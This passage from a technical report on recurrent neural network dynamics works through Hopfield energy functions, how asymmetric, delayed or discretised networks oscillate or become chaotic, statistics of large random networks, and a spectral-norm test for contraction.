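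If f is increasing, no term in this last sum can increase the energy. If the slope of f is positive everywhere, as it is for tanh, the energy is constant only when no neuron's state is changing. If the outputs are also bounded, the energy has a lower limit, so every trajectory approaches the set of fixed points. If the fixed points are isolated, each trajectory converges to one of them.

The neuron with w = 2 and b = 0 has E = 0 at y = 0 and E ≈ -0.33 at y = ±0.9575. These two outer points are minima of the energy, and a state that starts on either side of 0 converges to the minimum on that side. The fixed point at 0 is a local maximum, so a fixed point need not be a minimum of the energy.

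The proof needs symmetric weights, a constant b, increasing activations and a lower bound on E. Self-connections can have either sign, and the neurons may have different activations and time constants. But if even one activation is decreasing, the network may not converge. For example, suppose two neurons have symmetric weights w₁₁ = w₁₂ = w₂₁ = 2 and w₂₂ = -2, and neuron 1 uses tanh while neuron 2 uses -tanh. The minus sign has the same effect as reversing the signs of the weights out of neuron 2. Neuron 1 then excites neuron 2, which inhibits neuron 1, and the pair oscillates.

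For ReLU neurons the lower limit on E is not automatic. The integral for each neuron is y_i²/2, so

E = ½ yᵀ(I - W)y - bᵀy, with all y_i ≥ 0.

This function is bounded below for every b exactly when I - W is copositive, the condition Hahnloser and Seung found for bounded activity.

For the firing-rate form dx/dt = -x + f(Wx + b), the same energy works with x in place of y, as long as x stays within the range of f. If u_i is the i-th component of Wx + b, then

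dE/dt = -Σ_i [u_i - f⁻¹(x_i)] [f(u_i) - x_i].

The two brackets always have the same sign when f is increasing, so the energy again never rises.

Cohen and Grossberg proved convergence for a wider class of equations in 1983. Cessac and Samuelides, in *From Neuron to Neural Networks dynamics*, give its general form:

dx_i/dt = a_i(x) [c_i(x_i) + Σ_j w_ij f_j(x_j)].

The factor a_i must be positive. It sets how fast neuron i moves and may depend on the whole state, while c_i replaces the simple decay term -x_i. An energy for this model is

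E = -½ Σ_ij w_ij f_i(x_i) f_j(x_j) - Σ_i ∫₀^{x_i} c_i(s) f_i′(s) ds,

and differentiating it gives dE/dt = -Σ_i a_i f_i′ [...]², where the square contains the bracket from the network equation. One still has to check that trajectories stay bounded, since the functions c_i could drive the state to infinity.

Hopfield also related the stable states of the smooth network to those of the binary one. As the activation gets steeper with its range fixed, the integral terms shrink, and in the limit the two networks have the same stable states. As the activation gets flatter, the minima move inward from the corners of the box of possible outputs and disappear one at a time, each merging with a saddle point, until only the minimum at zero output remains. A smooth network can therefore lose some of the memories that a binary network with the same weights would keep.

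### Asymmetric matrices that can be rescaled

Some asymmetric networks are symmetric ones in disguise. Suppose we can find positive numbers d_i such that

d_i w_ij = d_j w_ji for all i and j.

If we multiply every term of the energy that belongs to neuron i by d_i, the derivation above gives dE/dt = -Σ_i d_i f′(x_i)(dx_i/dt)². Cessac and Samuelides present a theorem by Benaïm that covers this case and also allows the factors to depend on the state.

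Such numbers exist if the weights meet two requirements:

- w_ij and w_ji have the same sign, or are both zero.
- Around every closed loop of neurons, the product of the weights is the same in both directions.

With w₁₂ = 2, w₂₁ = 1, w₂₃ = 3, w₃₂ = 1, w₁₃ = 6 and w₃₁ = 1, the loop products w₁₂w₂₃w₃₁ and w₁₃w₃₂w₂₁ are both 6. Setting d₁ = 1 and working along the connections gives the other factors, d₂ = 2 and d₃ = 6. Two neurons form no such loop, so it is enough that their weights onto each other have the same sign.

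A symmetric matrix commonly loses its symmetry when all the weights into one neuron, or all the weights out of it, are multiplied by the same positive number. Rescaling can always restore the symmetry in this case. It can never do so when one neuron excites another but is inhibited by it, and the next section covers networks with such pairs. For binary neurons that update in sequence, *Discrete State Neural Networks and Energies* (Cosnard and Goles, 1997) gives a condition on the weights that holds exactly when an energy exists.

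### Simulating the continuous network in steps

Two-state cycles can return when a computer simulates a continuous network in steps that are too large, as the neuron with w = -2 showed. For a whole network in Hopfield form, the update with step size h is

x(k+1) = (1 - h) x(k) + h [W f(x(k)) + b].

According to Chen and Aihara's *Chaos and Asymptotical Stability in Discrete-time Neural Networks*, Marcus and Westervelt showed in 1989 that only fixed points and two-step cycles can be stable in one type of smooth discrete-time network.

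To exclude the cycles, we need a condition on the most negative eigenvalue of W. Let λ_min be the smallest eigenvalue, g the largest slope of f, and Δ the change in the outputs y during one step. We can bound the change in energy as follows, for h ≤ 1:

1. Write u = W y(k) + b. The weight and input terms of E change by -Δᵀu - ½ΔᵀWΔ.
2. The slope of f⁻¹ is at least 1/g, so the integral terms increase by at most x(k+1)ᵀΔ - |Δ|²/(2g).
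3. From the update rule, u - x(k+1) = (1/h - 1)[x(k+1) - x(k)]. An output changes at most g times as much as its state, and in the same direction, so [x(k+1) - x(k)]ᵀΔ ≥ |Δ|²/g.

Adding these up gives

E(k+1) - E(k) ≤ -½ Δᵀ [W + (2/h - 1)(1/g) I] Δ,

and the energy falls at every step that changes the outputs if

λ_min > -(2/h - 1)/g.

For tanh and w = -2, this condition gives the limit of 2/3 found earlier, so it cannot be weakened in this case. Ten tanh neurons that all inhibit each other with weight -1 have λ_min = -9, so the step must be below 0.2.

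At h = 1 the condition becomes λ_min > -1/g. Marcus and Westervelt give the same condition for neurons that update in parallel in *Dynamics of Analog Neural Networks with Time Delay*. Chen and Aihara prove conditions of this type for sigmoid neurons that keep part of their internal state from step to step. Their conditions agree with the inequality above at h = 1 but are stricter for smaller steps. For w = -2, they guarantee convergence only when h < 1/2. *Absence of Cycles in Symmetric Neural Networks* (Wang, Jagota and colleagues, 1998) covers several update orders, from parallel to sequential. It gives conditions that are sufficient, and in many cases necessary, for the discretised network to be as free of cycles as the continuous one.

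If only one neuron updates at a time, Δ has a single nonzero entry and the bound depends only on that neuron's self-connection. If no self-connection is negative, the convergence proof then holds for any symmetric W and any step up to h = 1.

### Delays

Signals in brains and circuits take time to arrive. Step 2 of the continuous-time proof fails when they do, because each neuron then responds to what the others did a little earlier. Marcus and Westervelt study

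dx_i/dt = -x_i(t) + Σ_j w_ij f(x_j(t - τ))

with symmetric weights and measure the delay τ in units of the time a neuron takes to relax. A long enough delay can produce a sustained oscillation. For a single tanh neuron with w = -2, the fixed point at 0 loses its stability at τ ≈ 1.21. For very long delays, the network behaves like one that updates in discrete steps, and the neuron alternates as before.

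They offer a simple criterion for avoiding oscillation when λ_min is negative:

τ < π/(2g|λ_min|).

In the single-neuron example this criterion gives 0.79, which is stricter than necessary. It comes from a linear analysis around zero and does not prove global stability, but the paper reports that simulations and experiments with a small electronic circuit support it. With steep activations the criterion demands much shorter delays than are needed, so the paper analyses the limit of very steep activations separately.

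In that limit, the critical delay for n neurons that all inhibit each other equally is ln[(n - 1)/(n - 2)]. This is 0.69 for three neurons but only about 0.01 for a hundred. Above the critical delay, a stable oscillation coexists with the fixed points, and the starting state determines which one the network reaches. Symmetric rings, in which each neuron connects only to its two neighbours, are much less prone to oscillation. They oscillate only if they are frustrated and have an odd number of neurons, and their critical delay increases with the size of the ring.

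Hopfield required delays to be considerably shorter than the neurons' integration time, but for a large inhibitory network, even a delay of a few percent of that time can be too long.

### What an energy function leaves open

The network is guaranteed to stop, but where it stops can depend on the order in which the neurons update. In the three-neuron example, if neuron 3 updates first, the state goes from (+,-,+) to (+,-,-) and stays there. This endpoint is the mirror image of the other one and has the same energy, -4. Without outside input, every state has a mirror image with equal energy, so a binary network always has at least two endpoints. According to Cessac and Samuelides, the number of fixed points in networks with random symmetric weights grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Guaranteeing a single fixed point requires further conditions on the weights, discussed in a later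 section.

The network may also stop at a state that nobody intended. Hopfield stored a set of patterns by adding up the products of their entries, w_ij = Σ_μ ξ_i^μ ξ_j^μ, where ξ_i^μ is the value (+1 or -1) of neuron i in pattern μ. This makes W symmetric. In his 1982 simulations with 30 neurons and five random patterns, about 85% of random starts led to a stored pattern or its mirror image. Another 10% ended in stable states of no obvious meaning, and 5% ended very close to a stored pattern. If the start differed from a stored pattern in at most five neurons, the network reached the nearest pattern more than 90% of the time. If it differed in twelve, the network did so 20% of the time. With 100 neurons and 15 patterns, only about half the patterns stayed nearly unchanged when the network started from them. When it started from the others, it still converged, but to a quite different state.

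A binary network with noisy neurons never stops changing state. Coolen shows that if the noise is of a suitable kind and the neurons update one at a time, the long-run probability of a state with energy E is proportional to e^(-E/T), where T is the noise level. For example, two neurons joined by a weight of 1 agree about 88% of the time at T = 1. This formula also requires symmetric weights and no self-connections.

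Convergence can take a very long time, but it is fast when the weights are small integers and there is no outside input. Each flip then lowers the energy by at least 2, and the energy always lies between -M and M, where M is the sum of |w_ij| over all pairs, so there can be at most M flips. For 100 neurons with weights of 1 or -1, that is at most 4,950 flips, which a computer can do almost instantly.

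With larger weights, this bound no longer guarantees fast convergence. *Exponential Transient Classes of Symmetric Neural Networks for Synchronous and Sequential Updating* (Goles and Martinez, 1989) constructs symmetric networks of n binary neurons that need at least 2^(n/3) steps to settle when all neurons update together, and at least 2^(n/6) when they update one at a time. For 300 neurons, these are about 10^30 and 10^15 steps. A proof of convergence alone does not rule out such networks, but small integer weights do. The bound M implies that these networks need exponentially large integer weights, so they are unlikely to arise by accident.

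Finding a stable state by methods other than running the network is also hard in the worst case. It is a local search problem, in which each state has an energy, we can quickly test whether flipping one neuron would lower it, and we want a state where no flip does. Such problems form the class PLS, for "polynomial local search". Schäffer and Yannakakis proved in 1991 that finding a stable state of a symmetric binary network is PLS-complete, which means that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. Nobody knows of such an algorithm. The theorem covers the worst case over arbitrary symmetric weights, and the search may well be easy in typical networks.

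In continuous time, a network can converge slowly because it starts near a saddle point or local maximum of its energy. The neuron dx/dt = -x + 2 tanh(x), started at x = 10⁻⁶, needs about 14 relaxation times to get away from zero.

### Modern Hopfield networks and changing inputs

The number of patterns that a classical Hopfield network can hold is only proportional to its number of neurons; Hopfield's own estimate was about 0.15 per neuron. Modern Hopfield networks, also called dense associative memories, have an energy with narrower wells around the stored patterns. In some versions the capacity grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A widely used energy for patterns ξ_μ is

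E(x) = ½|x|² - (1/β) ln Σ_μ exp(β ξ_μᵀx),

where β sets how narrow the wells are. The new state is a weighted average of the patterns,

x(k+1) = Σ_μ p_μ ξ_μ,

in which p_μ is proportional to exp(β ξ_μᵀx(k)) and the p_μ add up to 1. One such step is mathematically the attention operation found in many current AI systems.

The convergence proof is even shorter than the classical one. Call the logarithmic term L, so that E = ½|x|² - L. L is convex, and its gradient at x(k) is exactly x(k+1). A convex function lies above its tangents, so L increases by at least x(k+1)ᵀ[x(k+1) - x(k)], which gives

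E(k+1) - E(k) ≤ -½ |x(k+1) - x(k)|².

Although all neurons update together here, the network cannot cycle between two states, for any set of patterns. The weights are still symmetric if we imagine one hidden neuron for each pattern, which receives signals from the other neurons through the same weights it uses to send signals back.

Retrieval can still fail if β is too small. With a single neuron and the patterns 1 and -1, the update rule becomes x(k+1) = tanh(βx(k)), the same rule as for the neuron at the start of the report. At β = 5 the neuron settles within 0.0001 of a pattern, but for β ≤ 1 every start leads to 0, so neither pattern can be retrieved. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (Yampolskaya and Mehta, 2025) reviews classical and modern networks, with applications such as cell differentiation and molecular self-assembly.

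In all these models the user normally supplies a cue as the starting state and then leaves the network alone. If the input b keeps changing while the network runs, the energy of the continuous-time network obeys

dE/dt = -Σ_i f′(x_i)(dx_i/dt)² - Σ_i f(x_i) db_i/dt.

The last sum can be positive, so the energy can rise and the proof of convergence no longer applies. The proof still applies when the input is constant, and a constant input can help retrieval by removing unwanted wells, as a large enough input did for the neuron with w = 2.

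Another option is to let the input change the weights, as Betteti, Baggio, Bullo and Zampieri proposed in 2025. For example, we could multiply each pattern's contribution to W by a positive factor α_μ that increases with how well the input matches the pattern. The matrix Σ_μ α_μ ξ_μξ_μᵀ is symmetric for any choice of factors, so the convergence theorem still holds under a constant input, and the patterns that match the input get deeper energy wells. With four binary neurons, the orthogonal patterns (+,+,+,+) and (+,-,+,-), and factors of 1 and 0.5, the energies of the two patterns are -8 and -4. If the input changes faster than the network settles, the wells move while the state is still approaching one of them, and symmetry alone no longer guarantees convergence.

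## Finding out what asymmetric weights do

The continuous-time energy proof uses symmetry in its first step, where it differentiates E with respect to one output. If w_ij and w_ji differ, that step gives

∂E/∂y_i = -dx_i/dt + ½ Σ_j (w_ij - w_ji) y_j,

and the energy changes at the rate

dE/dt = -Σ_i f′(x_i)(dx_i/dt)² + ½ Σ_ij (w_ij - w_ji) y_j dy_i/dt.

The first sum still reduces the energy, but the second can have either sign. For two neurons, the second sum equals (w₂₁ - w₁₂) times the rate at which the point (y₁, y₂) sweeps out area around the origin, with anticlockwise motion counted as positive. If w₂₁ is larger than w₁₂, every anticlockwise lap adds energy in proportion to the area it encloses. Over each lap of a limit cycle, this gain equals the energy lost through the first sum.

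Garimella, Kicanaoglu and Gabbouj (2015) point out in *On the Dynamics of a Recurrent Hopfield Network* that the quadratic part of the energy depends only on the averages (w_ij + w_ji)/2. An asymmetric network therefore has the same energy as the symmetric network with averaged weights, although the two may behave very differently.

### Two neurons that never settle

Take two binary neurons that update together, with w₁₂ = 1, w₂₁ = -1 and no other weights. Neuron 1 copies neuron 2, and neuron 2 takes the opposite of neuron 1:

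s₁(k+1) = s₂(k), s₂(k+1) = -s₁(k).

From (+,+) the state goes to (+,-), (-,-), (-,+) and back to (+,+). A fixed point would need s₁ = s₂ and s₂ = -s₁, so there is none. Updating the neurons one at a time doesn't help, because there is still no state where neither would change. The averaged weights are zero, so the energy is 0 in all four states.

Cycles of length four are the only attractors of any binary network with purely antisymmetric weights (w_ij = -w_ji) and parallel updates, as Hwang, Folli and colleagues (2019), in *On the number of limit cycles in asymmetric neural networks*, note. To see why, assume there is no outside input and no u_i is ever exactly zero, and follow the total input strength M(k) = Σ_i |u_i(k)|. Antisymmetry gives

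M(k+1) - M(k) = Σ_i [s_i(k+2) + s_i(k)] u_i(k+1).

Since s_i(k+2) has the sign of u_i(k+1), no term is negative, and a term is zero only if s_i(k+2) = -s_i(k). M can take only finitely many values, so it must stop rising. From then on the state changes sign every two steps, so it repeats every four.

The cycling persists when noise is added. Coolen shows that a noisy binary network with parallel updates reaches an equilibrium without net circulation only if its weights are symmetric. In the long run, the noisy version of the pair above visits all four states equally often, so a histogram of its states looks like pure noise and the cycle is visible only in the order of the visits.

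In *Competition, stability, and functionality in excitatory-inhibitory neural circuits*, Betteti, Retnaraj and colleagues (2025) replace the energy shared by all neurons with a separate energy for each neuron, which contains only that neuron's incoming weights. They then look for Nash equilibria, states in which no neuron could lower its own energy by changing alone. In the binary pair, neuron 1 has the energy -s₁s₂ and neuron 2 has s₁s₂. This is the game of matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, and it has no equilibrium without random play. The framework helps to interpret the states where an asymmetric network can rest, but it does not by itself prove that the network will reach them.

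With continuous neurons we can watch the stable points disappear. Consider

dx/dt = -x + W tanh(x), W = [[2, -b], [b, 2]].

At b = 0 this is two separate copies of the neuron with w = 2, now in Hopfield form. There are four stable points at (±1.915, ±1.915), four saddle points between them and an unstable origin. As b grows, each stable point moves towards one of the saddles. At the stable point where both outputs are positive,

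b y₂ = 2y₁ - artanh(y₁).

The right-hand side is at most 0.533, and y₂ is about 0.98 at that maximum, so there is no solution once b exceeds about 0.54. Rotating the plane by 90 degrees leaves the equations unchanged, so all four stable points merge with saddles at the same value of b.

After that the origin is the only fixed point, and it is unstable because its Jacobian has eigenvalues 1 ± bi. The state stays bounded, since neither component can exceed 2 + b in magnitude in the long run. By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, a bounded trajectory in the plane that stays away from fixed points must approach a closed orbit. At b = 1, each component oscillates between about -2.5 and 2.5, and one cycle takes about 16 relaxation times.

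At b = 0.55 a lap takes well over 150 relaxation times. The state spends most of that time moving slowly past the four places where the stable points used to be. A simulation of length 30 could easily miss the oscillation, and the user could not detect it from the size of the weights.

### Asymmetric networks that still converge

It would be wrong to conclude that asymmetry generally produces complicated behaviour. In continuous time, the most asymmetric networks of all are among the simplest. Suppose W is purely antisymmetric, f is tanh and there is no input. The function V = Σ_i ln cosh(x_i) then obeys

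dV/dt = -Σ_i x_i tanh(x_i) + yᵀWy.

The last term is zero for every antisymmetric W because each product y_i y_j appears twice with opposite weights. V therefore falls until the state reaches zero, however large the weights are. The binary pair that cycled forever has an antisymmetric W, but its continuous version spirals into the origin.

Networks that can be rescaled to symmetry converge too, as the previous section showed. Two further classes need different arguments.

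**Cooperative networks.** In a cooperative network no neuron inhibits another, but the weights w_ij and w_ji can be unequal. Suppose every component of the state is rising at some moment. The velocities obey a linear equation whose matrix, the Jacobian, has no negative entries off the diagonal. If one velocity drops to zero while the others are still positive, its rate of change cannot be negative, so no component ever starts to fall. A bounded state whose components never fall must converge.

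Most starting states are not of this kind, but Morris Hirsch proved in the 1980s that if every neuron can influence every other, directly or through intermediaries, almost all bounded trajectories approach the set of fixed points. One exception is a cycle in a ring of five tanh neurons, each exciting the next with a weight slightly above 3.24, but the slightest disturbance makes the state leave this cycle. The theorem also covers networks in which reversing the sign of some neurons removes all the inhibition, such as two neurons that inhibit each other.

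This result does not carry over to discrete time. Asymmetric binary networks with only non-negative weights can have cycles longer than two states. For example, if three binary neurons in a ring each copy the one before, the state (+,-,-) comes back after three steps. Garimella and colleagues observed that their own networks of this kind always reached a fixed point or a cycle of two states.

**Excitatory–inhibitory networks.** Neurons in the brain are usually either excitatory or inhibitory, and rescaling cannot make a connected pair of opposite types symmetric. Seung, Richardson and colleagues (1997), in *Minimax and Hamiltonian Dynamics of Excitatory-Inhibitory Networks*, found a Lyapunov function for the following case:

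τ_x dx/dt = -x + f(Ax - By + u)
τ_y dy/dt = -y + g(Bᵀx - Cy + v)

Here x holds the excitatory activities and y the inhibitory ones, u and v are constant inputs, and τ_x and τ_y are the two populations' time constants. A and C must be symmetric, and the weights between the populations must be equal and opposite.

The idea is easiest to see with one neuron of each type, no inputs and the identity as the activation function. The three weights are a, b and c, and we define p = dx/dt and q = dy/dt.

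1. Start from a kinetic energy, K = ½τ_x p² + ½τ_y q². Its rate of change is (a - 1)p² - (1 + c)q². The terms -bpq and +bpq, which come from the connections between the neurons, cancel because those connections are equal and opposite.
2. Define S = ½(1 - a)x² + bxy - ½(1 + c)y². The motion of the excitatory neuron lowers S and that of the inhibitory neuron raises it, so dS/dt = -τ_x p² + τ_y q².
3. Combine the two as L = K + rS for some number r. Then dL/dt = -(1 - a + rτ_x)p² - (1 + c - rτ_y)q².

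L falls whenever the state moves, provided that a < 1 + rτ_x and c > rτ_y - 1. In the general proof, Seung and colleagues replace K with a function suited to increasing nonlinear activations, and a and c with ratios that play the role of the extreme eigenvalues of A and C. If the activations are bounded with slopes of at most 1, and C has no negative eigenvalues, we can choose r just below 1/τ_y. Convergence then requires only that

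largest eigenvalue of A < 1 + τ_x/τ_y.

The network tolerates more self-excitation when its inhibition is faster. An excitatory neuron that drives an inhibitory one and receives inhibition back suppresses its own activity after a delay. Its activity therefore oscillates, but the oscillation dies out unless the neuron also excites itself strongly enough to replace the activity that is lost.

The paper analyses a competitive network in which many ReLU neurons excite themselves with weight a and share a single inhibitory neuron. The first condition is again a < 1 + τ_x/τ_y. Because ReLU is unbounded, the network also needs a < 2, which keeps L bounded below. For this network the two conditions are also necessary, because the fixed points become unstable when either fails. Several neurons can stay active together when a < 1, but exactly one wins when a > 1. A designer who wants a single winner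 with a = 1.5 therefore needs an inhibitory time constant less than twice the excitatory one.

In general the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The pair with W = [[2, -b], [b, 2]] fails them for every b above zero, because its second neuron inhibits the first but excites itself, and no choice of r can satisfy both inequalities. Yet its four stable points persist for b up to 0.54. A later proof in *Minimax Dynamics of Optimally Balanced Spiking Networks of Excitatory and Inhibitory Neurons* (2020) covers only trajectories on which no neuron switches on or off, although the network also converged in some simulations with switching.

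### Weights that are almost symmetric

Real circuits never match w_ij and w_ji perfectly, and even a small mismatch can cause sustained oscillation. *Existence and characterization of limit cycles in nearly symmetric neural networks* (Di Marco, Forti and Tesi, 2002) gives the exact condition under which limit cycles appear arbitrarily close to symmetry in a class of networks. The cycles arise through a Hopf bifurcation, in which a pair of complex eigenvalues crosses the imaginary axis, the fixed point at the origin becomes unstable, and a small stable oscillation grows out of it.

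Two neurons are enough to show this:

dx/dt = -x + W tanh(x), W = [[1.01, -0.01], [0.01, 1.01]].

The symmetric part has self-weights of 1.01, and the antisymmetric part is about a hundredth as large. The eigenvalues at the origin are 0.01 ± 0.01i, so the state spirals outward, and there is no other fixed point where it could settle.

*Vector Fields and Neural Networks* (Vilela Mendes and Taborda Duarte, 1992) gives a method for estimating the size and speed of such a cycle. It splits the equations into a part from the symmetric weights, which runs downhill on an energy, and a part from the antisymmetric weights, which circulates without loss. In this approximation, the antisymmetric weights set the frequency and the symmetric part sets the amplitude. Here each component swings between about -0.2 and 0.2, and one cycle takes more than 600 relaxation times.

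If we reduce the off-diagonal weights from 0.01 to 0.003, four stable points return. The largest mismatch that leaves them in place is about 0.0035 with self-weights of 1.01, compared with 0.54 with self-weights of 2. In the network with self-weights of 1.01, the stable points have only just split off from the origin and attract weakly, so a weak rotation can destroy them.

This agrees with a general result that Vilela Mendes and Taborda Duarte recall for systems whose motion always decreases an energy function. If no fixed point has a zero eigenvalue, sufficiently small changes to the equations preserve the qualitative behaviour, except when trajectories run from saddle to saddle in one exceptional arrangement. The result doesn't give a bound on how small the changes must be. Di Marco and colleagues also highlight cases where the amplitude of the cycle is very sensitive to manufacturing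 errors in the connections. This sensitivity depends strongly on the activation function, and also on the weight matrix and the network's size. Anyone relying on approximate symmetry should therefore check how strongly the fixed points attract.

### Chaos with two neurons

Two continuous-time neurons under constant input cannot be chaotic, because the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem limits their long-run behaviour to fixed points, closed orbits and paths connecting fixed points. In discrete time the state moves in jumps, so the theorem does not apply and two neurons can be chaotic. Xin Wang proved in 1991 that a network of one excitatory and one inhibitory sigmoid neuron, without inputs, goes through a series of period doublings to chaos.

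A tanh network shows how this can happen. Let neuron 1 excite both neurons and neuron 2 inhibit both, with weights of equal size for each receiving neuron:

x₁(k+1) = tanh(α[x₁(k) - x₂(k)])
x₂(k+1) = tanh(β[x₁(k) - x₂(k)])

The next state depends only on the difference z = x₁ - x₂, which obeys z(k+1) = tanh(αz(k)) - tanh(βz(k)). If α is well above β, this function rises steeply from zero, peaks, and then falls as the second neuron's output approaches the first's. Maps with a single hump are the classic source of chaos in one dimension.

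We can keep α four times as large as β and increase both, starting from a positive z. With α = 4 and β = 1, z settles at about 0.50. With 8 and 2, it ends up alternating between 0.21 and 0.54. With 32 and 8, one trajectory runs 0.0018, 0.043, 0.549, 0.0003, rising twice and then dropping below where it began. Li and Yorke proved in 1975 that a continuous map of an interval with such a trajectory has cycles of every length, and uncountably many starting points whose trajectories never settle into any cycle. Their theorem does not establish whether this is true of typical starting points, since a stable cycle can exist alongside the chaotic set.

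### Large random networks

The standard model for large networks comes from a 1988 paper by Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers. The network is dx/dt = -x + W tanh(x) with N neurons, and every weight is an independent random number with mean zero and variance g²/N. The factor 1/N keeps the total input to a neuron at about the same size however large the network is, so g measures the overall coupling strength.

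When N is large, the eigenvalues of W are spread evenly over a disc of radius g centred on zero. The origin is stable as long as all of them have real part below 1, which means g < 1. With 1,000 neurons and g = 1.5, a typical weight is only about 0.05, but around 110 eigenvalues have real part above 1.

The variance of each neuron's input explains why activity dies out below g = 1. The input is a sum of many small, nearly independent terms, so its variance is g² times the average of tanh²(x). The state x is a smoothed version of this input, so it cannot vary more than the input does. Since tanh²(x) is at most x², the average of x² is at most g² times itself, so it must be zero when g < 1. Above g = 1, the activity can sustain itself. *Ergodicity Breaking and High-Dimensional Chaos in Random Recurrent Networks* (2025) describes the original result as a transition from a quiescent phase, where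 all dynamics cease, to ongoing and highly irregular activity.

The threshold is sharp only in the limit of infinitely many neurons. Sherf, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity and dynamics of partially symmetric random neural networks*, simulated 3,000 networks of 700 neurons at g = 1.2, and 740 of them, about a quarter, settled at a fixed point. A single network with g slightly above 1 may therefore settle too. Activity just above the transition is also extremely slow, as *Kinetic energy in random recurrent neural networks* (2025) notes, so it takes a long simulation to tell whether a network will settle.

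Irregular activity can also be temporary. If every neuron has a sufficiently strong excitatory connection to itself besides its random weights, the network behaves chaotically for a time that grows exponentially with N, then settles at one of exponentially many stable fixed points. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) reviews this case. With a few hundred neurons, the irregular activity would last longer than a human lifetime, so the network is chaotic for practical purposes even though it eventually converges.

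The random network with g > 1 has many fixed points too, but they are unstable. According to Sherf and colleagues, earlier work found that their average number grows roughly as e^((g-1)²N) just above the transition, or about 20,000 for 1,000 neurons at g = 1.1. Researchers disagree about whether these points shape the chaotic motion. One reason for doubt is that the fixed points and the trajectories typically lie at different distances from the origin, and the gap widens as g increases.

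### Between symmetric and asymmetric

Let each pair of weights w_ij and w_ji have a correlation η. At η = 1 the matrix is symmetric, at 0 the two weights are independent, and at -1 the matrix is antisymmetric. For a matrix with average weight near zero, one can estimate η by dividing the sum of all products w_ij w_ji by the sum of all w_ij², leaving out self-connections.

The correlation turns the disc of eigenvalues into an ellipse that reaches g(1 + η) along the real axis and g(1 - η) along the imaginary axis. The origin therefore loses stability at g = 1/(1 + η):

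| Correlation η | Origin unstable above | Behaviour of a large network beyond that |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | g = 0.5 | settles at one of many fixed points |
| 0.5 | g = 0.67 | slow, irregular activity |
| 0 | g = 1 | chaos |
| -0.5 | g = 2 | faster chaos |
| -1 | never | does not apply: it always settles at zero |

The origin of a symmetric network (η = 1) thus becomes unstable at half the coupling strength needed when the weights are independent (η = 0), yet only the symmetric network always settles at a fixed point. When the origin is unstable, the state moves away from it, and whether it then settles depends on the other fixed points. The energy function guarantees that some of these are stable at η = 1, whereas a large network at η = 0 has almost no stable fixed points.

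Sherf and colleagues measured what happens in between. They held g(1 + η) constant so that all the networks were equally far past the point where the origin loses stability. In networks of 2,000 neurons at g(1 + η) = 1.4, raising η from about -0.7 lowered both the largest Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast nearby trajectories separate, and the number of dimensions the activity explored. In networks of 700 neurons at g(1 + η) = 1.2, the share of runs that settled rose from 25% at η = 0 to 99% at η = 1. The remaining 1% were presumably just slow to settle, since symmetric networks always converge. They left networks with negative η out of this part of the study because stable fixed points were so rare in them.

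Below η = -0.7 the trend reverses, and the Lyapunov exponent drops sharply. This is partly because the comparison holds g(1 + η) at 1.4, so g has to rise to 14 at η = -0.9. Such strong weights push most neurons into the flat ends of tanh, where a small change of state hardly affects the output. The eigenvalues also cluster closer to the imaginary axis, which favours regular oscillation over chaos.

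The same paper derives a formula for the number of fixed points, which gives far more of them when correlations are negative. I would not rely on the formula, because just past the threshold, for positive η, it gives an average below one, although the origin is always a fixed point. The authors acknowledge that it does not give the true count there. For negative η, the predicted number jumps from one to exponentially many as soon as the origin loses stability, and this result also needs independent confirmation. The simulations do not depend on the formula.

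### Counting the cycles of binary networks

Binary networks allow a direct count, because a computer can follow every one of the 2^N states to its attractor. Hwang and colleagues did this for random networks with parallel updates and up to 20 neurons, or 32 when each weight could take only two values. They combined the counts with a calculation for large N. Extrapolated to 100 neurons, their results give roughly the following averages:

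| | η = 1 | η = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed points | 4 × 10⁸ | 1 |
| Cycles of two states | 10¹⁷ | fewer than 1 |
| Attractors of all kinds | about 10¹⁷ | 36 |
| Length of the longest common cycles | 2 | 3 × 10⁹ |

The symmetric network has an enormous number of attractors, all of them short. The network with independent weights has only a few dozen, but some are too long for an observer to recognise as cycles, which is the form chaos takes in a system with finitely many states.

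The change between the two regimes came at a correlation of η ≈ 0.5 in earlier simulations, which weighted each cycle by the size of its basin of attraction. Hwang and colleagues count every cycle once and get about 0.39, or 0.32 after a refinement. Long cycles tend to have large basins, so as η falls, they dominate the results of random starts before they dominate the count. The figure of 0.5 is therefore more relevant to someone who starts a network from random states. Between about 0.33 and 0.5, two-state cycles are still exponentially numerous, but their basins are so small that a random start almost never reaches one.

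Asymmetry slows convergence even when η is above 0.5. For any η below 1, the typical time to reach an attractor grows exponentially with the number of neurons, whereas in random symmetric networks it grows only as a power of that number. A large network with η = 0.9 may therefore take longer to reach a fixed point or a two-state cycle than anyone can simulate.

All these thresholds assume that the weights have no structure beyond the pairwise correlation. Trained weights usually have more structure, which can greatly change the dynamics. *Ergodicity Breaking and High-Dimensional Chaos in Random Recurrent Networks* adds a simple shared pattern to the random weights and finds persistent activity, chaos, and a phase between them in which the neurons fluctuate chaotically but in synchrony. The values of g and η for a trained network are therefore only a rough guide to its dynamics, and two networks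 with the same values can behave differently.

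## Testing from the weights whether a network forgets its starting state

The tests below apply to the weight matrix of a particular trained network, whereas random-matrix theory describes typical networks. A network that passes any of them contracts, and so forgets its starting state. None of the tests requires knowledge of the input, which may change at every step.

### The spectral norm

The spectral norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. It equals the largest singular value of W, and any numerical library computes it. If ‖W‖ < 1 and the slope of f lies between -1 and 1, the discrete-time firing-rate network contracts. The proof follows two states x and x′ through one step:

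1. The activation cannot increase the difference in any component, so |f(Wx + b) - f(Wx′ + b)| ≤ |W(x - x′)|.
2. By the definition of the norm, |W(x - x′)| ≤ ‖W‖ |x - x′|.

The input cancels in the first line. In continuous time, the state moves towards the value the discrete-time network would jump to, so the gap shrinks at a rate of at least 1 - ‖W‖.

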